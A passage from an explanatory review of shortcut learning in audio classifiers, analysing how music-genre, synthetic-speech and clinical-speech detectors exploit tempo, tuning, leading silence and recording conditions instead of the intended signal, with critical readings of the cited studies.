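The system measures how closely a ten-second stretch of music matches copies of itself delayed by up to four seconds, and passes the result to a neural network. Music with a strong beat matches itself well at delays of one beat, two beats and so on. Sturm worked out from this design that the system could not be using melody, harmony or instruments, yet it labelled 190 of the 206 test recordings correctly.

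He then stretched or compressed the recordings in steps of 1%, without changing their pitch, until the system's answers changed. With changes of at most 6%, he could lower its accuracy to chance or raise it to 100%. Changing the pitch by as much as 16% had little effect. The fall to chance is a worst case, not the accuracy to expect from small variations in tempo, because Sturm searched for a change that would make the system mislabel each recording. Still, when he tried a range of stretches of up to 8%, half of the recordings received three different labels.

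Several further experiments tested whether the system had learned anything about rhythm as well.

Sturm made 200 recordings, each of a noise burst repeating at a steady rate between 50 and 260 bursts per minute. They all had the same trivial rhythm, yet the system gave them different dance labels with high confidence, depending on the rate. Stressing every second, third or fourth burst changed the labels little. A stress on every third burst did not make the system favour "waltz", although a waltz has three beats to the bar.

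He also changed the tempo of real music. The system labelled every cha-cha in the test set a rumba at about 96 beats per minute, a tango at 130, a waltz at 142 and a samba at 146.

In the last experiment, a program generated 6,020 random rhythms with four beats to the bar, using the instruments and tempo of a jive. The system classified 447 of them with maximum confidence, including 128 as jives and 122 as waltzes.

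The bursts are the most direct evidence, because they show that speed alone was enough to produce confident answers. Sturm concludes, slightly more cautiously, that the system used some cue closely related to tempo. The system must have done more than measure the beat, since it seldom confused dances whose tempos overlap. A classifier that Sturm built from tempo alone did confuse them, and it roughly matched the neural network only after he halved or doubled the tempo for certain dances. He chose the factor using each dance's correct label, which a real classifier wouldn't know, so the adjusted result isn't a fair baseline. But it suggests that the network may have combined tempo with some cue for when to count at half or double speed.

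Ranking systems by accuracy could also have led researchers to reject a better one. Sturm imagines a system that recognises the rhythm of a waltz perfectly and guesses at the other dances. Its average recall would be about 28.5%, so few people would publish it.

### Tuning

A more modern neural network may have used instrument tuning as a shortcut. Most music uses a standard tuning in which the A above middle C is 440 Hz. Shifting a recording up by a semitone, the distance between neighbouring piano keys, moves this A to about 466 Hz, the next note in standard tuning. Shifting it by half a semitone moves the A to about 453 Hz, between the two notes. Few listeners would hear either shift as a change of genre.

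Qin and Lerch, in *Tuning Frequency Dependency in Music Classification* (2019), took a network already trained to tag songs and trained it further on GTZAN and on FMA-small, a collection of 8,000 clips in eight genres. Its accuracy was 88.0% on GTZAN and 61.9% on FMA-small. They then shifted the pitch of the test clips by up to five semitones in either direction, with four to six steps per semitone.

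Accuracy declined for larger shifts, as expected, because voices and instruments begin to sound unnatural. But it also peaked at or near whole semitones and dipped in between, so the network was sensitive to tuning. Damage from the pitch-shifting software can't easily explain why a shift of one semitone did less harm than a shift of half a semitone, because that damage should increase with the size of the shift.

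The pattern was strong for pop and weak for jazz. Qin and Lerch point out that synthesisers normally default to 440 Hz, while players of acoustic instruments tune them by hand, so the training clips in acoustic genres probably had more varied tuning. When they added clips with small pitch shifts to the training set, the peaks and dips disappeared. They warn that developers usually shift clips by whole semitones, which could leave the classifier still dependent on tuning.

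Qin and Lerch describe tuning as a confounding variable, but their experiment doesn't establish that it was a shortcut. It may have been, since exact 440 Hz tuning might be more common in pop than in blues. The network may instead have learned to recognise genres from notes at standard pitches and performed worse on notes between them, which could happen even if tuning was the same in every genre. Training on small pitch shifts would fix either problem. Measuring the tuning of the clips in each genre would show whether tuning could have served as a cue. Shifting only the clips of one genre during training would show whether the network can learn to use that cue.

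## Do synthetic-speech detectors rely on silence?

The ASVspoof datasets have been about as central to research on synthetic speech as GTZAN was to research on music genre. Their best-studied fault is a difference in how much silence comes at the start of genuine and fake recordings. In the test data of the 2019 edition, a typical genuine recording starts with about three quarters of a second of silence, while a typical fake one starts with a twentieth of a second.

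### The ASVspoof benchmarks

*The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2025) describes the two main ways of making fake speech. Text-to-speech turns written text into a voice, and voice conversion makes a recording of one person sound like another person saying the same words. Spoofing means using such speech to fool an automatic speaker verification system, which checks whether speakers are who they claim to be. ASVspoof is a series of public challenges for detectors that protect these systems by separating "bona fide" (genuine human) speech from "spoofed" speech.

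The first challenge, in 2015, used synthetic and converted speech, and the second, in 2017, used genuine speech replayed through a loudspeaker. The 2019 edition covered both in separate tasks, called logical access (synthetic and converted speech) and physical access (replays). In 2021 the organisers added a deepfake task. ASVspoof 5, the latest edition, uses speech from crowdsourced volunteers and includes some attacks designed to mislead detectors.

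Most of the work on silence concerns the 2019 logical access task. Its training set has 25,380 clips, about nine in ten of which are fakes made by six speech generators, labelled A01 to A06. The evaluation set has 71,237 clips of other speakers, with fakes from thirteen generators, A07 to A19, only two of which reuse an algorithm from the training set. This is a harder test than the random splits of GTZAN, because a detector can't pass it by recognising familiar voices or the quirks of the six training generators. But a detector could still pass it by relying on a cue that most generators share.

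Detectors can use silence as a cue to tell synthetic speech from real speech. *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2021) explains that developers usually cut silence from the recordings used to train a text-to-speech system, because pauses of arbitrary length make training harder. The finished system therefore starts speaking immediately, whereas people pause before the first word and after the last. The paper cites earlier work on replayed speech by Bhusan Chettri and others, who found that silence was also correlated with the label there and examined its effect on older types of classifier.

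### How far duration alone goes

Müller and colleagues trained a small neural network on a single number per recording, the length of the leading silence in seconds. Its equal error rate on the evaluation set was 15.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. On a development set with the same six generators as the training data, the rate was 31.1%. The network did better on the unfamiliar generators in the evaluation set because more of them produced very short silences. On the two 2021 tasks with synthetic speech, the same approach had equal error rates of 19.9% and 17.4%.

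This shows that the cue was available. To see how much full detectors gained from it, the researchers trained three larger networks on spectrogram-like features under three conditions. The networks received either the original recordings, a random 2.4-second excerpt, or the recordings with the silence at both ends removed. The table gives equal error rates on the evaluation set, in percent.

| Network | Original recordings | Random excerpts | Ends trimmed |
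|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 5.9 | 24.7 | 27.2 |
| CNN-GRU | 7.5 | 20.0 | 26.3 |
| LSTM | 8.3 | 19.1 | 27.3 |

Without reliable access to the silence, all three detectors did worse than the tiny network whose only input was the length of the silence. The error rate of RawNet2, an official baseline for the 2021 challenge, rose from 3.6% to 15.5% when the researchers trained it on trimmed audio.

The development-set results suggest that silence helped detectors recognise speech from unfamiliar generators. The CNN-GRU network trained on trimmed audio had an error rate of 0.7% on the development set, so it could recognise speech from the six familiar generators well without silence. But what it had learned about them was of little use on the thirteen generators in the evaluation set, whereas the silence cue did carry over. King calls detecting speech from a new kind of generator a fundamental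 problem of the field, and the shortcut made that problem look closer to solved in this benchmark than it was.

Müller and colleagues also tested an LSTM trained on the original recordings after trimming the silence from the test audio only. Its error rate rose from 7.4% to 35.3%. Some of that increase could be due to domain shift, since few of the training recordings started immediately with speech. The experiment did not control for this.

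### Length or content?

Recorded silence contains faint room noise and microphone hiss, which a generator may reproduce badly. Müller and colleagues therefore accept the content of silence as fair evidence of synthesis and object only to the use of its duration. Trimming removes both cues, so the table above doesn't show how much the detectors rely on each.

Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, summarise two later investigations. Zhang and colleagues concluded in 2023 that both the proportion of silence and its content contributed to detection, and that text-to-speech output contains proportionally less silence than genuine speech. Removing the silence made some text-to-speech attacks harder to detect, even when the researchers retrained the detector. The organisers of ASVspoof 2021 had included hidden subsets of the evaluation data from which software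 had removed all non-speech segments. The top-ranked systems did worse on these subsets, and their performance fell more for text-to-speech than for voice conversion. This would be expected if the duration of silence matters, because a converted recording can keep the original speaker's pauses.

The hidden subsets are useful evidence because nobody could tune a system to them. But as in the LSTM experiment, the systems had been trained on speech with its pauses intact, which weakens the evidence.

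A more direct way to isolate duration is to build a detector that receives nothing else. Negroni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores*, combine five small networks, or experts, each trained to spot one known flaw of synthetic speech, such as an overly smooth spectrum. An expert learns from pairs of genuine recordings, one untouched and one with that flaw added artificially, and never trains on real fakes. Its output is then converted into a log-likelihood ratio,

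ℓ = log [ *p*(features | fake) / *p*(features | genuine) ],

so that 0 is neutral and positive values favour "fake". Adding up the five values gives the verdict. On text-to-speech attacks from ASVspoof 2019, the equal error rate was 19.8%.

The researchers then added a sixth expert for the lengths of silences, and the error rate fell to around 12%. This expert's output was strongest for the two generators built on a system called Tacotron 2, with values of 2.27 and 2.05. A value of 2.27 means odds of almost ten to one in favour of "fake", for a generator on which the other five experts had given almost no signal. Zhang and colleagues had also found that removing silence worsened detection most on the Tacotron 2 attacks, and they attributed this to the lack of silence at the ends of those attacks.

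Negroni and colleagues think the improvement shows that the sixth expert exploits a flaw in the dataset. They are probably mostly right, but this expert receives the lengths of all silences, including pauses between words. Unnatural timing within a sentence could be a real flaw in synthetic speech, and the 12% figure doesn't separate its effect from that of the missing silence at the ends.

### Training and testing with and without silence

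Elabid and Arar ran the control that the 2021 LSTM experiment lacked. They froze WavLM Base, a twelve-layer speech encoder pretrained on 960 hours of recorded speech, and trained a small classifier on the output of one layer at a time. Researchers often rank layers by error rate in this way to find where in an encoder the evidence of synthesis lies. The ranking is misleading if a layer ranks high because it preserves silence well.

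For every layer, they trained one classifier on the original ASVspoof 2019 recordings and another on trimmed ones, and tested each on both kinds of audio. Trimming removed any audio at either end that was more than 40 decibels quieter than the recording's loudest moment. They repeated the training with five random seeds. These are the equal error rates for layer 4 in one of two versions of the classifier.

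| Training audio | Tested on original audio | Tested on trimmed audio |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.48% | 7.75% |
| Trimmed | 5.37% | 5.99% |

Trimming the test audio lowered the first classifier's score by 6.27 percentage points and the second's by only 0.62, so the trimmed clips are not much harder in themselves. Unfamiliar conditions can't easily explain the difference either, since the second classifier hadn't trained on the original recordings and still did slightly better on them than on trimmed ones. This is good evidence that the first classifier relied on something in the silent ends. The pattern held at every layer. Classifiers trained on original audio lost between 6.3 and 19.9 points when the test audio was trimmed, while those trained on trimmed audio lost between 0.1 and 4.1.

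The detectors also used evidence other than silence. The first classifier still did far better than guessing on trimmed audio, and training without silence gave an error rate of about 6%. Both error rates are much lower than those of the 2021 networks on trimmed audio, which suggests that a large pretrained encoder provides other evidence that carries over to new generators.

The ranking of layers was only partly preserved when silence was removed, with a Kendall's τ of 0.58 between the two rankings on the ASVspoof evaluation set. Layer 5 was the best in both, but layer 1 dropped from sixth place to last as its error rate rose from 3.2% to 16.0%. Elabid and Arar found that they could predict the length of the leading silence about equally well from any layer, so the first layers don't contain more information about silence. Perhaps they contain less other evidence, so a classifier trained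 on them relies more on the silence. The rankings still support the conclusion that the best layers are somewhere in the lower middle, but the placing of the earliest layers is unreliable.

The effect also varied greatly between generators, which an average over all thirteen attacks doesn't show. When the researchers trimmed both training and test audio, the error rate for A10, one of the Tacotron 2 systems, rose from 3–4.5% to 20–29%. For A17, a voice conversion system, it fell by about one percentage point.

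### When the cue points the other way

Elabid and Arar also tested their classifiers on In-the-Wild, a collection of genuine and fake recordings of public figures. In that collection, the median leading silence is 0.00 seconds for genuine speech and 0.24 seconds for fakes, the reverse of the pattern in ASVspoof. A simple classifier trained on silence lengths from ASVspoof had an error rate of 49% to 58% on In-the-Wild, which is about chance or worse.

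The WavLM classifiers improved only modestly on this collection when they could no longer learn the ASVspoof pattern. At layer 4, training and testing on trimmed audio lowered the error rate from 18.3% to 15.1%, but with only 54 speakers in each class, this difference could be due to chance. The improvement was statistically clearer at layers 5 to 9. Silence therefore explains only a small part of the gap between the error rates of 1.5% on ASVspoof and 18% on recordings from elsewhere.

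Fakes also begin with extra silence in FakeAVCeleb, a widely used dataset of about 21,000 videos in which the face, the voice or both may be fake. Boldisor and colleagues first reported this for videos in which both the face and the voice are fake. In *DeepFake Doctor*, Klemt, Segna and Rohrbach (2025) then found the silence in every category with a fake voice.

To measure the effect of leading silence, Klemt and colleagues built a detector that uses both picture and sound, and tested it on categories of fake that they had left out of training. The most informative category combines a real picture with a fake voice, because the picture alone contains no evidence of the fake. One version of the detector, trained on consecutive frames from a fixed starting point, had an AUC of 0.9998 on this category. When the researchers cut the leading silence from the test videos, its AUC fell to 0.537,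 close to guessing. Another version fell from 0.743 to 0.387, so it tended to rate the fakes as more genuine than the real videos. It may have learned to treat the absence of leading silence as a sign of authenticity.

To fix this, they started each training clip at a random point in the video, so that the silence at the beginning was no longer a reliable cue. One version with this change and more widely spaced frames scored 0.993 on the same category and lost less than 0.01 after trimming.

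Random excerpts had worked much less well for Müller and colleagues, whose networks then had error rates of 19% to 25%. The datasets probably explain the difference. A single program generated all the fake voices in FakeAVCeleb, so a detector that could no longer use silence could still learn the sound of that program, which was also present in the test data. The high score after the remedy shows that the detector no longer depended on silence, but not that it would recognise fake voices from another generator.

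Comparing the length of silences by eye can also miss a problem. In DeepSpeak v1, a newer video dataset, silences in real and fake videos looked similar in length, except that two kinds of fake were overrepresented among the shortest silences. But the AUC of detectors trained without random starts fell by more than 0.08 on one of those kinds after trimming.

### What trimming costs

Müller and colleagues suggested publishing a version of ASVspoof without the leading silence, but trimming software can leave some of it behind. If a click or a breath precedes a pause, the software cuts at that sound and keeps the pause. After trimming at 40 decibels, Elabid and Arar found more than 50 milliseconds of leading silence in 6.7% of the genuine evaluation recordings and 3.0% of the fakes. A classifier that used only the remaining silences had an error rate of 33% to 36%, which is better than guessing,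 so a detector trained on trimmed audio could still rely on silence.

Stricter trimming, with a threshold of 15 decibels, removed a median of 54% of each genuine recording, which may have included breaths or quiet consonants as well as silence. The error rate of the best-performing setup on the development data rose from 5.0% to 6.2%, and the agreement between layer rankings with and without silence dropped to around 0.4. These changes could mean that the milder trimming had left some of the shortcut in place, or that the stricter trimming removed real evidence of synthesis. Nobody listened to the removed audio, so we can't tell which explanation is right from this experiment.

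Silences may contain real evidence that speech is synthetic. *Phonetically Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection* (Chhibber, Mishra and Kinnunen, 2026) describes a detector that weights different classes of speech sound separately. On three datasets, including ASVspoof 2019 and ASVspoof 5, the closures at the edges of silences ranked among the most informative classes, along with sounds such as "t", "s" and "m". On ASVspoof 2019, this might partly reflect the silence shortcut in another form. But the paper also cites research in which breathing and unnatural pauses helped to reveal fakes. Negroni and colleagues report that one generator in ASVspoof 5 produces unnaturally blank silences, and a forensic examiner would consider a pause without any room sound relevant.

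A compromise is to trim only the ends and keep the pauses within the speech. Negroni and colleagues did this with the genuine speech used to train their expert models, and also equalised its peak loudness, another property that can differ between sources. But trimming the ends still discards the room noise before the first word.

To avoid this loss, Müller and colleagues propose instead adding recordings until the silences are equally long in both classes. A detector could then use what the silence contains but not how long it lasts. Dataset builders would have to balance the lengths separately for each generator, because A10 and A17 differ so much. They would also need genuine speech from many rooms and microphones. If it all came from one studio, a detector could use that studio's noise as a new shortcut.

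## Do classifiers of illness hear the illness or the recording?

Parkinson's disease affects loudness, pitch and articulation, and Alzheimer's disease affects language and memory, so researchers hope to detect both from a cheap recording of speech. Some of their classifiers score above 90% on public collections of clinical speech. But as with synthetic speech, classifiers can predict the label using only the parts of these recordings in which nobody speaks.

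### Small collections from different places

Clinical collections are often small. TORGO, a popular collection of dysarthric speech (speech impaired by poor control of the muscles), has only about 15 speakers, who each recorded many clips. With so few people, patients and healthy controls will differ in many ways by coincidence. ComParE, a common feature set, contains 6,373 measurements of each recording. If seven patients and eight controls differed only at random, any one measurement would have a 2 in 6,435 chance of separating the two groups perfectly. If the measurements were independent of each other, about two of the 6,373 would therefore do so by chance.

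Researchers can catch such coincidences with a speaker-independent split, the equivalent of the artist filter in music. The split doesn't help if the two groups' recordings differ systematically in how they were made, because the test set then contains the same difference. Such a difference can arise unintentionally. *Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening* (2026) points out that patients often join a study through a clinic and controls through some other channel, so the two groups may record on different devices or in different rooms.

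Medical researchers call such properties confounders. Age and sex can be confounders too, because both affect the voice.

### Alzheimer's disease and the silences of the Pitt corpus

The Pitt corpus is the largest public collection for detecting Alzheimer's disease from speech. In its main task, people describe a drawing to an interviewer. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024), Liu, Feng and colleagues used transcript timings to separate the participant's speech, the interviewer's speech and the silences. They joined each recording's silences into one clip, which hid the length of individual pauses. They then fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0, a pretrained speech encoder, on each kind of clip. No participant appeared in both training and test data.

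They then reduced the steady background noise in the recordings, scaled them to the same peak volume, and trained new classifiers. For comparison, they did all of this with Mandarin recordings of the same task from a hospital in Shanghai. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Recordings | Everything | Participant's speech | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitt, original | 97.2 | 90.3 | 98.9 |
| Pitt, processed | 82.0 | 77.4 | 63.1 |
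| Mandarin, original | 81.0 | 73.5 | 57.3 |
| Mandarin, processed | 80.7 | 74.8 | 58.8 |

On the original Pitt recordings, the classifier did best when it received no speech. After processing, its accuracy on silence was no better than always answering "Alzheimer's", which would be right about 63% of the time because the researchers had selected 168 patients and 99 controls.

There is also good evidence that classifiers trained on ordinary recordings used whatever cue the silences contained. The processing lowered accuracy on complete Pitt recordings by 15 points but hardly changed the Mandarin results, so it probably didn't remove much real evidence of the disease, although the Mandarin recordings may have been cleaner already, which would make this a weaker check. Liu and colleagues also trained a classifier only on participants' speech and tested it only on interviewers' speech. It still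 identified the participant's diagnosis 83.1% of the time. A Mandarin classifier got only 64.1% in the same test, not far above the 59% it could get by always giving the same answer, which is some evidence against the explanation that interviewers speak differently to confused patients.

In these experiments, noise reduction and volume scaling were applied together, so either the noise or the recording level could have revealed the diagnosis. Some cues may also survive such processing. The organisers of ADReSSo, a 2021 challenge based on the Pitt corpus, had already reduced the noise and equalised the volume, yet a classifier trained on the silences in that data was 61.3% accurate. The two classes are almost equal in size, and with 235 clips this is about three standard errors above guessing. The silences may have kept some trace of the recording conditions, or the software that located them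 may have left in some breaths and quiet speech.

Some earlier work had reported much higher accuracy on the original recordings than on the challenge versions, up to 94.2% compared with less than 80%. Part of that gap could have looked like the result of a better model.

### Dysarthria without speech

TORGO and UA-Speech, a collection with 15 patients and 13 controls, have a similar problem. Their creators wanted to improve speech recognition for people with dysarthria, and varied recording conditions can help with that. Other researchers then used them to train classifiers that tell patients from controls.

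Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi (2022), in *On using the UA-Speech and TORGO databases*, trained seven published types of classifier on the speech alone and again on the non-speech segments alone. They held out one speaker at a time, trained on all the others, and classified the held-out speaker by majority vote over that speaker's clips. On UA-Speech, six of the seven classifiers got at least 81% of the speakers right from speech. All seven did better on non-speech, and two reached 100%.

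The contrast was greater on TORGO. The approach that did best on non-speech segments classified every speaker correctly from them, but got only 71.1% right from speech. A standard classifier that used spectral features got 60% right from speech and 88.9% from non-speech segments. With only 15 speakers, each one accounts for almost 7 percentage points, so small differences mean little. But luck can't easily explain a perfect score, because coin tosses would classify all 15 correctly only about once in 33,000 attempts.

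Signs of illness in the non-speech segments don't explain the TORGO results well. Those segments can contain signs such as laboured breathing, and the software that detected the speech may have misplaced the boundaries of dysarthric words, leaving faint pieces of them in the "non-speech". But it would be odd for a few breaths and scraps of words to reveal more about dysarthria than the speech itself.

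Schu and colleagues also estimated the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the loudness of the speech with that of the background. The patients' average was 11.3 decibels lower than the controls' in UA-Speech and 6.1 decibels lower in TORGO. A weak voice also lowers the ratio, so the patients' rooms were not necessarily noisier. An operator might also have turned up the recording level for quiet speakers, which would have amplified the noise too. The illness would then have caused the extra noise indirectly, but a classifier that relied on that noise would still fail wherever someone set the level differently.

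Both collections remain in use. *Enhancing Speaker-Independent Dysarthric Speech Severity Classification with DSSCNet and Cross-Corpus Adaptation* (2025) describes a severity classifier trained on them after the silences at the start and end of the UA-Speech clips were trimmed. Trimming shortened the patients' recordings from about 66 hours to 36, but it doesn't remove the background noise during speech.

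### Five collections compared

Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, looked for the same problem in TORGO and four other collections: NeuroVoz and MDVR-KCL (Parkinson's disease), an extended version of the DAIC interviews (depression), and UCLASS (stuttering). UCLASS has no fluent speakers, so the task there was to distinguish recordings made in a clinic from those made at University College London. This can show whether the recording site is detectable from the audio, but not whether a stuttering classifier relies on that information.

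For each collection, they trained classifiers on the first second of every recording, on the full recording, and on the non-speech segments joined together. They repeated this after reducing the noise with software. About 80% of the speakers were used for training and the rest for testing. To turn each clip into numbers, they used the ComParE measurements, a smaller set of 88 measurements called eGeMAPS, or the output of wav2vec 2.0. The classifier was always an ensemble of decision trees.

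The score is weighted F1, the average of the classes' F1 scores weighted by class size. Each value below is the average of the published scores for the three sets of features.

| Collection | Speakers | First second | Full | Non-speech | First second, denoised | Full, denoised | Non-speech, denoised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | 15 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| DAIC | 275 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
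| NeuroVoz | 112 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| MDVR-KCL | 37 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| UCLASS (site) | 128 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.64 |

Jouaiti and Ma conclude that, across all the datasets, classifiers often did as well or better with silence as with full recordings. The scores support this much better for some datasets than for others.

The DAIC scores may not show that the classifiers learned anything. Only 66 of the 275 participants count as depressed, so a program that always answers "not depressed" would be right for 76% of participants. Its F1 would be 0.86 for that class and 0 for the other, so its weighted F1 would be 0.76 × 0.86, or about 0.66. This baseline could be somewhat different for the actual test set, where the proportion of depressed participants may differ. Most of the 18 DAIC scores are between 0.60 and 0.69, and the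 highest is 0.75. If full recordings and silence both give roughly the baseline score, the match between them isn't evidence of a shortcut.

It is also strange that the first second and the full interview gave the same score to two decimal places with each of the three feature sets before noise reduction. Perhaps the classifiers mostly gave the same answer whatever they received, but a mistake in preparing the files could also have produced the matching scores.

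DAIC has other problems that are easier to document. *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026) describes the original version, DAIC-WOZ, as small, noisy and prone to leakage between training and test data. The labels come from participants' answers to a questionnaire, not from a diagnosis. The interviewer may also provide cues. In DAIC-WOZ, an animated character called Ellie interviews 189 people using a fixed set of 191 prompts, which *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (2026) says is meant to reduce differences due to the interviewer. But a person in another room operates her, and *DAIC-WOZ* (2024) lists "that's great" and "i'm sorry" among her available responses. If the operator chose more sympathetic responses for people who seemed depressed, a classifier could learn the operator's impression from Ellie's half of the conversation.

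On MDVR-KCL, classifiers scored much lower on non-speech than on full recordings, as one would expect if they needed the speech. With ComParE features, the score fell from 0.87 to 0.52, about what guessing would give, and the other two feature sets also showed large drops. After noise reduction, the ComParE score on non-speech rose to 0.87, while the other two rose only slightly, to 0.60 and 0.54. A fifth of 37 speakers is seven or eight people, so the large ComParE increase may be due to chance.

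NeuroVoz has two almost equal classes, so guessing would score about 0.5, but classifiers scored between 0.65 and 0.71 on non-speech. Noise reduction lowered these scores to between 0.48 and 0.62. A faint difference in background noise would explain this pattern, even though all participants were reportedly recorded with the same equipment and in the same conditions. However, with only about 22 speakers in the test set, the difference between 0.68 and 0.5 is less than two standard errors. The scores for the first second provide little evidence about shortcuts here because participants were already speaking in 90% of the first seconds, compared with about 15% in TORGO.

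TORGO gives the clearest result for an illness, with non-speech scores of 0.82, 0.90 and 0.90, but it also has the smallest test set, about three speakers. Tossing a coin for each speaker would classify all three correctly one time in eight, however many of their clips were tested. When Schu and colleagues tested every TORGO speaker in turn, using wav2vec 2.0 features from a frozen encoder, they classified only 57.8% correctly from non-speech. This suggests that the choice of speakers mattered, though the classifiers on top of the encoder also differed, which could explain part of the gap. The evidence for a shortcut in TORGO therefore comes mainly from the 2022 results, though the newer ones also support it. A Shapley-value analysis pointed to loudness, but equalising the volume left the non-speech score at 0.92, so loudness doesn't seem to be the whole explanation.

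On UCLASS, classifiers predicted the recording site from non-speech with scores of up to 0.89, and noise reduction lowered the best score to 0.66. If researchers recorded patients at one site and controls at the other, a classifier could probably tell the two groups apart by the sound of the room.

Jouaiti and Ma also trained classifiers on the first second of each recording and tested them on full recordings. The scores were 0.73 for TORGO, 0.75 for DAIC, 0.78 for NeuroVoz, 0.65 for MDVR-KCL and 0.84 for UCLASS. They take these scores as a sign that the features are unlikely to represent speech usefully. That is plausible for TORGO, where the first second is usually silent, and for the recording site. But on NeuroVoz, the classifier could have learned from a second of speech.

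They state that their study neither shows that all of the performance comes from confounders nor identifies the sources of the cues. They recommend that researchers routinely test classifiers on short excerpts and non-speech segments. This is good advice, but the results would be easier to interpret if researchers also reported the score from always giving the same answer and rotated the test speakers, as Schu and colleagues did.

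### COVID-19 and matched participants

Researchers can compare patients with similar controls instead of removing a cue from the audio. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) did this in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, with far more people than any of the collections above. Their review found 93 papers that reported evidence for detecting COVID-19 from sound, 44 of which gave an AUC or F1 above 0.90.

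The researchers collected recordings from 67,842 volunteers as part of the British government's response to the pandemic. The volunteers read out a sentence, exhaled sharply and coughed into their own phones or computers. All of them had recently taken a PCR test, and 23,514 had tested positive. The researchers fixed their analysis plan in advance. When they split the data randomly, keeping each participant's recordings in either the training set or the test set, their best classifier had an AUC of 0.846 using only the recordings of the sentence.

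Recruitment made this task easier. Many participants came through the national testing service, which mostly tested people because they had symptoms. Others came from a survey that tested a random sample of the population, most of whom were healthy. As a result, 96% of the infected participants had symptoms, compared with 27% of the others. For a yes/no cue, AUC is the average of the shares of infected and uninfected people it classifies correctly. Asking whether participants had any symptoms would therefore give an AUC of (0.96 + 0.73) / 2, or about 0.85, the same as the audio classifier.

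To remove this advantage, Coppock and colleagues matched the participants:

1. They sorted the test participants into groups that shared the same recruitment channel, ten-year age band, gender and answers to six questions about symptoms and asthma.
2. In each group, they counted the infected and the uninfected.
3. They kept everyone on the smaller side and drew the same number at random from the larger side.

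A group with 40 infected and 15 uninfected people, for example, would contribute 15 of each. Across all groups, this left 907 infected and 907 uninfected participants. A classifier that only recognised a blocked nose could no longer do better than chance, because blocked noses were equally common among infected and uninfected participants. The audio classifier's AUC fell to 0.619. Retraining on a matched training set raised it only to 0.635, so a mismatch between training and test data explains little of the drop.

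But some of the lost performance was legitimate, because COVID-19 causes coughs and matching removes that cue along with the effects of recruitment. Coppock and colleagues argue, however, that people can report a cough in a questionnaire, so a recording is only useful if it adds information that the questionnaire doesn't. They allow for exceptions, such as passive monitoring or people who have a reason to lie.

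To estimate performance in practice, the researchers also assembled a test group that resembled the general population, in which 65% of infected people and 20% of uninfected people had symptoms. The table compares the AUC of the audio classifier with that of a single question about symptoms.

| Test group | Audio | Any symptoms? |
|---|---|---|
| As recruited | 0.846 | 0.85 |
| Simulated general population | 0.733 | 0.73 |
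| Matched | 0.619 | 0.50 |

The two columns are almost identical until symptoms stop being informative, so the classifier probably detected mostly symptoms, although similar scores alone don't prove it. In the simulated population, a program that used a full symptom checklist, plus details such as age and smoking, scored 0.757, slightly better than audio. Combining the checklist with audio raised the score to 0.787, so the recordings added a little. But when the researchers weighed infections prevented against needless isolation, neither the checklist nor the combination was always the better choice. They also found that a checklist outscored the audio classifiers in another group's data, with 0.81 against 0.66 to 0.68.

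The remaining 0.619 could reflect an effect of COVID-19 on the voice that people don't notice themselves. It could also come from confounders that nobody recorded, such as background sounds or unreported symptoms. Two exploratory analyses suggested that such confounders explain part of it, but Coppock and colleagues consider these results inconclusive.

### Matched studies in 2026

*Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening* has the same problem with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition more common in older people. After matching patients and controls by age, the researchers still found a signal in the voice, and gender didn't explain it. They could not rule out differences in microphones, rooms or operators, which they call their study's most substantive limitation. Matching by age would not remove the effect of a microphone that only the patients used. To address that,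 the researchers would have needed to note which device each person used or give both groups the same one.

Matching also doesn't guarantee that a classifier works for everyone in the matched groups. In *Sex Differences in the Detection of Parkinson's Disease from Speech* (2026), detection in men was not significantly better than chance in any dataset, while detection in women was better than chance only in the larger ones. A single average score for men and women would hide this difference.

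In *Motor, Cognitive, or Corpus?*, Kopar, Gijsen and colleagues (2026) tested how well Parkinson's classifiers perform under new conditions. They trained simple classifiers on the outputs of nine frozen speech encoders and on one set of standard acoustic measurements, using Spanish, German and Czech collections with equal numbers of patients and controls. When the same people repeated a task in the same session, balanced accuracy fell by only 1.9 points on average. It fell by 12.5 points between clean and noisy Spanish recordings of different people, and by 16.3 points between collections in different languages.

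Classifiers trained on clean recordings of people reading aloud lost 16.3 points on noisy ones, while those trained on noisy recordings lost only 6.6 points on clean ones. The classifiers clearly depended on recording conditions, but domain shift could cause these drops without any shortcut, because noise can mask the signs of illness and the severity of illness differs between the collections. The second drop may be smaller because training on noisy speech made the classifiers use more robust cues.

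Kopar and colleagues also tested whether the classifiers recognised Parkinson's disease in particular. They applied the classifiers to speech from older Germans taking cognitive tests, whom they had matched by sex and, as closely as possible, by age and education. Only 9 of 540 combinations of encoder, training data and task separated Parkinson's patients from controls even moderately well. With 18 people in each group, chance could account for all nine. The best classifier trained on German speech also gave higher Parkinson's scores to people with dementia than to their matched controls, and it couldn't tell the two illnesses apart. The higher scores for dementia are harder to attribute to chance, because the researchers hadn't selected the classifier for its response to dementia.

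Age, sex and education alone distinguished the Parkinson's patients from the dementia patients with an AUC of about 0.74. After adjustment for these differences, the speech classifiers scored between 0.50 and 0.55. Kopar and colleagues interpret this as a lack of evidence that the classifiers detect anything specific to Parkinson's disease. Most earlier studies could not have revealed the problem because they compared patients only with healthy people.

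## Can background sounds and mixing stand in for the target sound?

In the clinical collections, the cue probably came from the room, the microphone or the recording level. For classifiers of everyday sounds, the cue can be another sound in the same clip, such as rain in a recording of a crow.

### Sounds add together

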